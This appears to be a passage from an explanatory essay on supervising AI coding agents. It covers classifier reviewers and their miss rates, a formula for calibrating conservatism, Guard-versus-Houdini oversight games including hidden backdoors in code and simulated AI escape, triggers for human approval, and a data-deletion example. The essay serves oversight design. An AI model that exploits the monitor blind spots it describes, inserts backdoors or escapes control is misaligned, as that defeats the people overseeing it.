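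Hiding the agent's explanations doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer can reach the same wrong conclusion on its own. The agent and the reviewer may also read the same mistaken instructions. In Claude Code, a project's standing instructions guide both the agent and the classifier. If those instructions wrongly define an inactive customer as one who hasn't logged in for two years, the agent will probably follow that definition and the classifier will have no basis for blocking the agent's actions.

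Several different reviewers may be safer than one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* combines overseers that can include small models and simple checks. In a test on software tasks, weaker overseers successfully restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to behave badly. After each action, the system adjusts λ, the weight it gives to the overseers' concerns:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

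Here η sets the size of each adjustment, α is the target rate of harm, and the loss can be 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one. With a target of 1%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 99 harmless actions lower it. The system therefore becomes more cautious when its overseers prove unreliable.

This depends on someone noticing the harm. If all the overseers approve a script that destroys invoices and nobody notices for a year, the system records a loss of 0 and becomes slightly less cautious.

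### When each overseer supervises a stronger one

OpenAI found that more capable reviewer models were better at detecting risk and at understanding what the user wanted. A company can therefore upgrade the reviewer as its agents improve, but it then needs a reason to trust the new reviewer. It might use the old reviewer to check the new one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of this kind, called nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger model. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only about 73% of the time.

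They model each step as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

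More steps can help because each one covers a smaller gap in capability. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, but the model to be overseen is 600 points more capable than the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard ends up 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. With three steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so all three succeed about 44% of the time. But if the game favours the Houdini at equal capability, one step is best.

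Engels and colleagues had language models play four games to estimate how performance changes with general ability. They then calculated the chance of success when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, using the best number of steps:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player with a secret role | 13.5% |
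| Backdoor Code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The debate result is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In general, success falls as the gap in ability grows.

Backdoor Code is the game closest to approving a proposal, since the Guard has to judge a program that passes its tests. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but these were no harder to detect, which is encouraging for reviewers.

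These estimates are probably too pessimistic for an agent that makes honest mistakes, because the Houdinis were trying to win. They may be too optimistic for large software projects, where a harmful change can involve several files. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but if each model in the chain inherits the same blind spot, adding steps won't remove it.

### Which decisions to leave to people

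An international group that Singapore convened in May 2026, with members from AI companies, governments and universities, recommends that people decide only at chosen points. Otherwise, they can monitor agents or review actions in batches. The group also says that developers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority suggests four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. A trigger based on the kind of action is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a fault. For example, a company can require a person to approve every deletion from its live database, even those that look routine.

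Evidence of reliability should come from similar work. An agent that has edited 10,000 files without causing harm hasn't shown that it can safely delete customer records.

One reason to keep people on high-stakes decisions is that the model reviewing actions in their place can miss things. Anthropic accepts that auto mode, with its original 17% miss rate, was arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviewed every action carefully, and that it can't simply replace careful human review of important infrastructure. People may also know things about the business that the model doesn't, and some decisions depend on their preferences. With only a few high-stakes decisions a day, they have time to investigate each one.

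But people don't become careful just because an action is important. If the reviewer misses 17% of bad proposals, a second check by someone as inattentive as the testers would only lower that to about 15%, assuming their misses are independent. Human approval is worth keeping if the person approving has enough time, information and expertise.

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to involve a person. In their survey of 21 engineers, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Hedwig gives each proposed action a score based on 13 features, such as the size of the change, its security sensitivity and how often the developer approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, it approves the action silently, approves it and adds a line for the developer to read later, or stops to ask.

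Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks involving 11 edits. For a simulated cautious developer, a judge model labeled 4 of the edits as needing a check-in. Hedwig checked in on all 4 and on 2 others, while Claude Code, with the developer's preferences in its instructions, checked in on 2 of the 4. For a simulated permissive developer, no edit needed a check-in, but Hedwig still checked in 4 times. The test is too small to show which approach is better.

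Hedwig also has the weakness of any system that learns from an approval log. If a developer repeatedly clicks "yes" without reading, Hedwig requests approval less often. Fixed rules for irreversible actions avoid this problem.

### The deletion script under automatic approval

In the account-deletion example, a person would normally still decide whether to approve the plan, which contains Fault A, the deletion of paying customers who never log in. If the employee doesn't think of those customers and approves the plan, the agent writes the script. Neither company's system reviews the script at this point, because it is an ordinary file inside the project folder.

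The reviewer gets involved when the agent asks to run the script on the live database. Auto mode's default rules are likely to block a deletion there unless the user's request clearly covers it. If the classifier blocks the command, the employee can confirm that the agent should delete these accounts from the live database. The employee already wanted this, so confirming it wouldn't reveal either fault.

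The reviewer probably knows no more than the agent does about customers who never log in. Even if the agent had printed a list showing that some of the selected accounts had recent payments, auto mode's classifier wouldn't see the list. The Codex reviewer might see it or look up the payments, but it has no particular reason to check them.

Fault B, the deletion of invoices that were never archived, is easier to catch. Anthropic instructs its classifier to consider what a script does if the agent wrote it earlier in the session, so the classifier could detect that the script deletes more than it copies. But it mainly decides whether the user authorised the action, not whether the code is correct. The plan mentions deleting "linked records", which could easily include invoices, so a reviewer who doesn't know the business may approve both faults.

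The company can add some of this knowledge to its policy. A rule against deleting billing records without an archived copy would give the reviewer a specific reason to look for Fault B. A rule that paying customers count as active would address Fault A, but the reviewer can enforce that rule only if it can find out who has paid. Having the script check for recent payments before it deletes an account would be more reliable.

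Someone who knows the billing system has to think of these rules. The company could also show that person the command, the script and a sample of the selected accounts, and ask them to approve the deletion.
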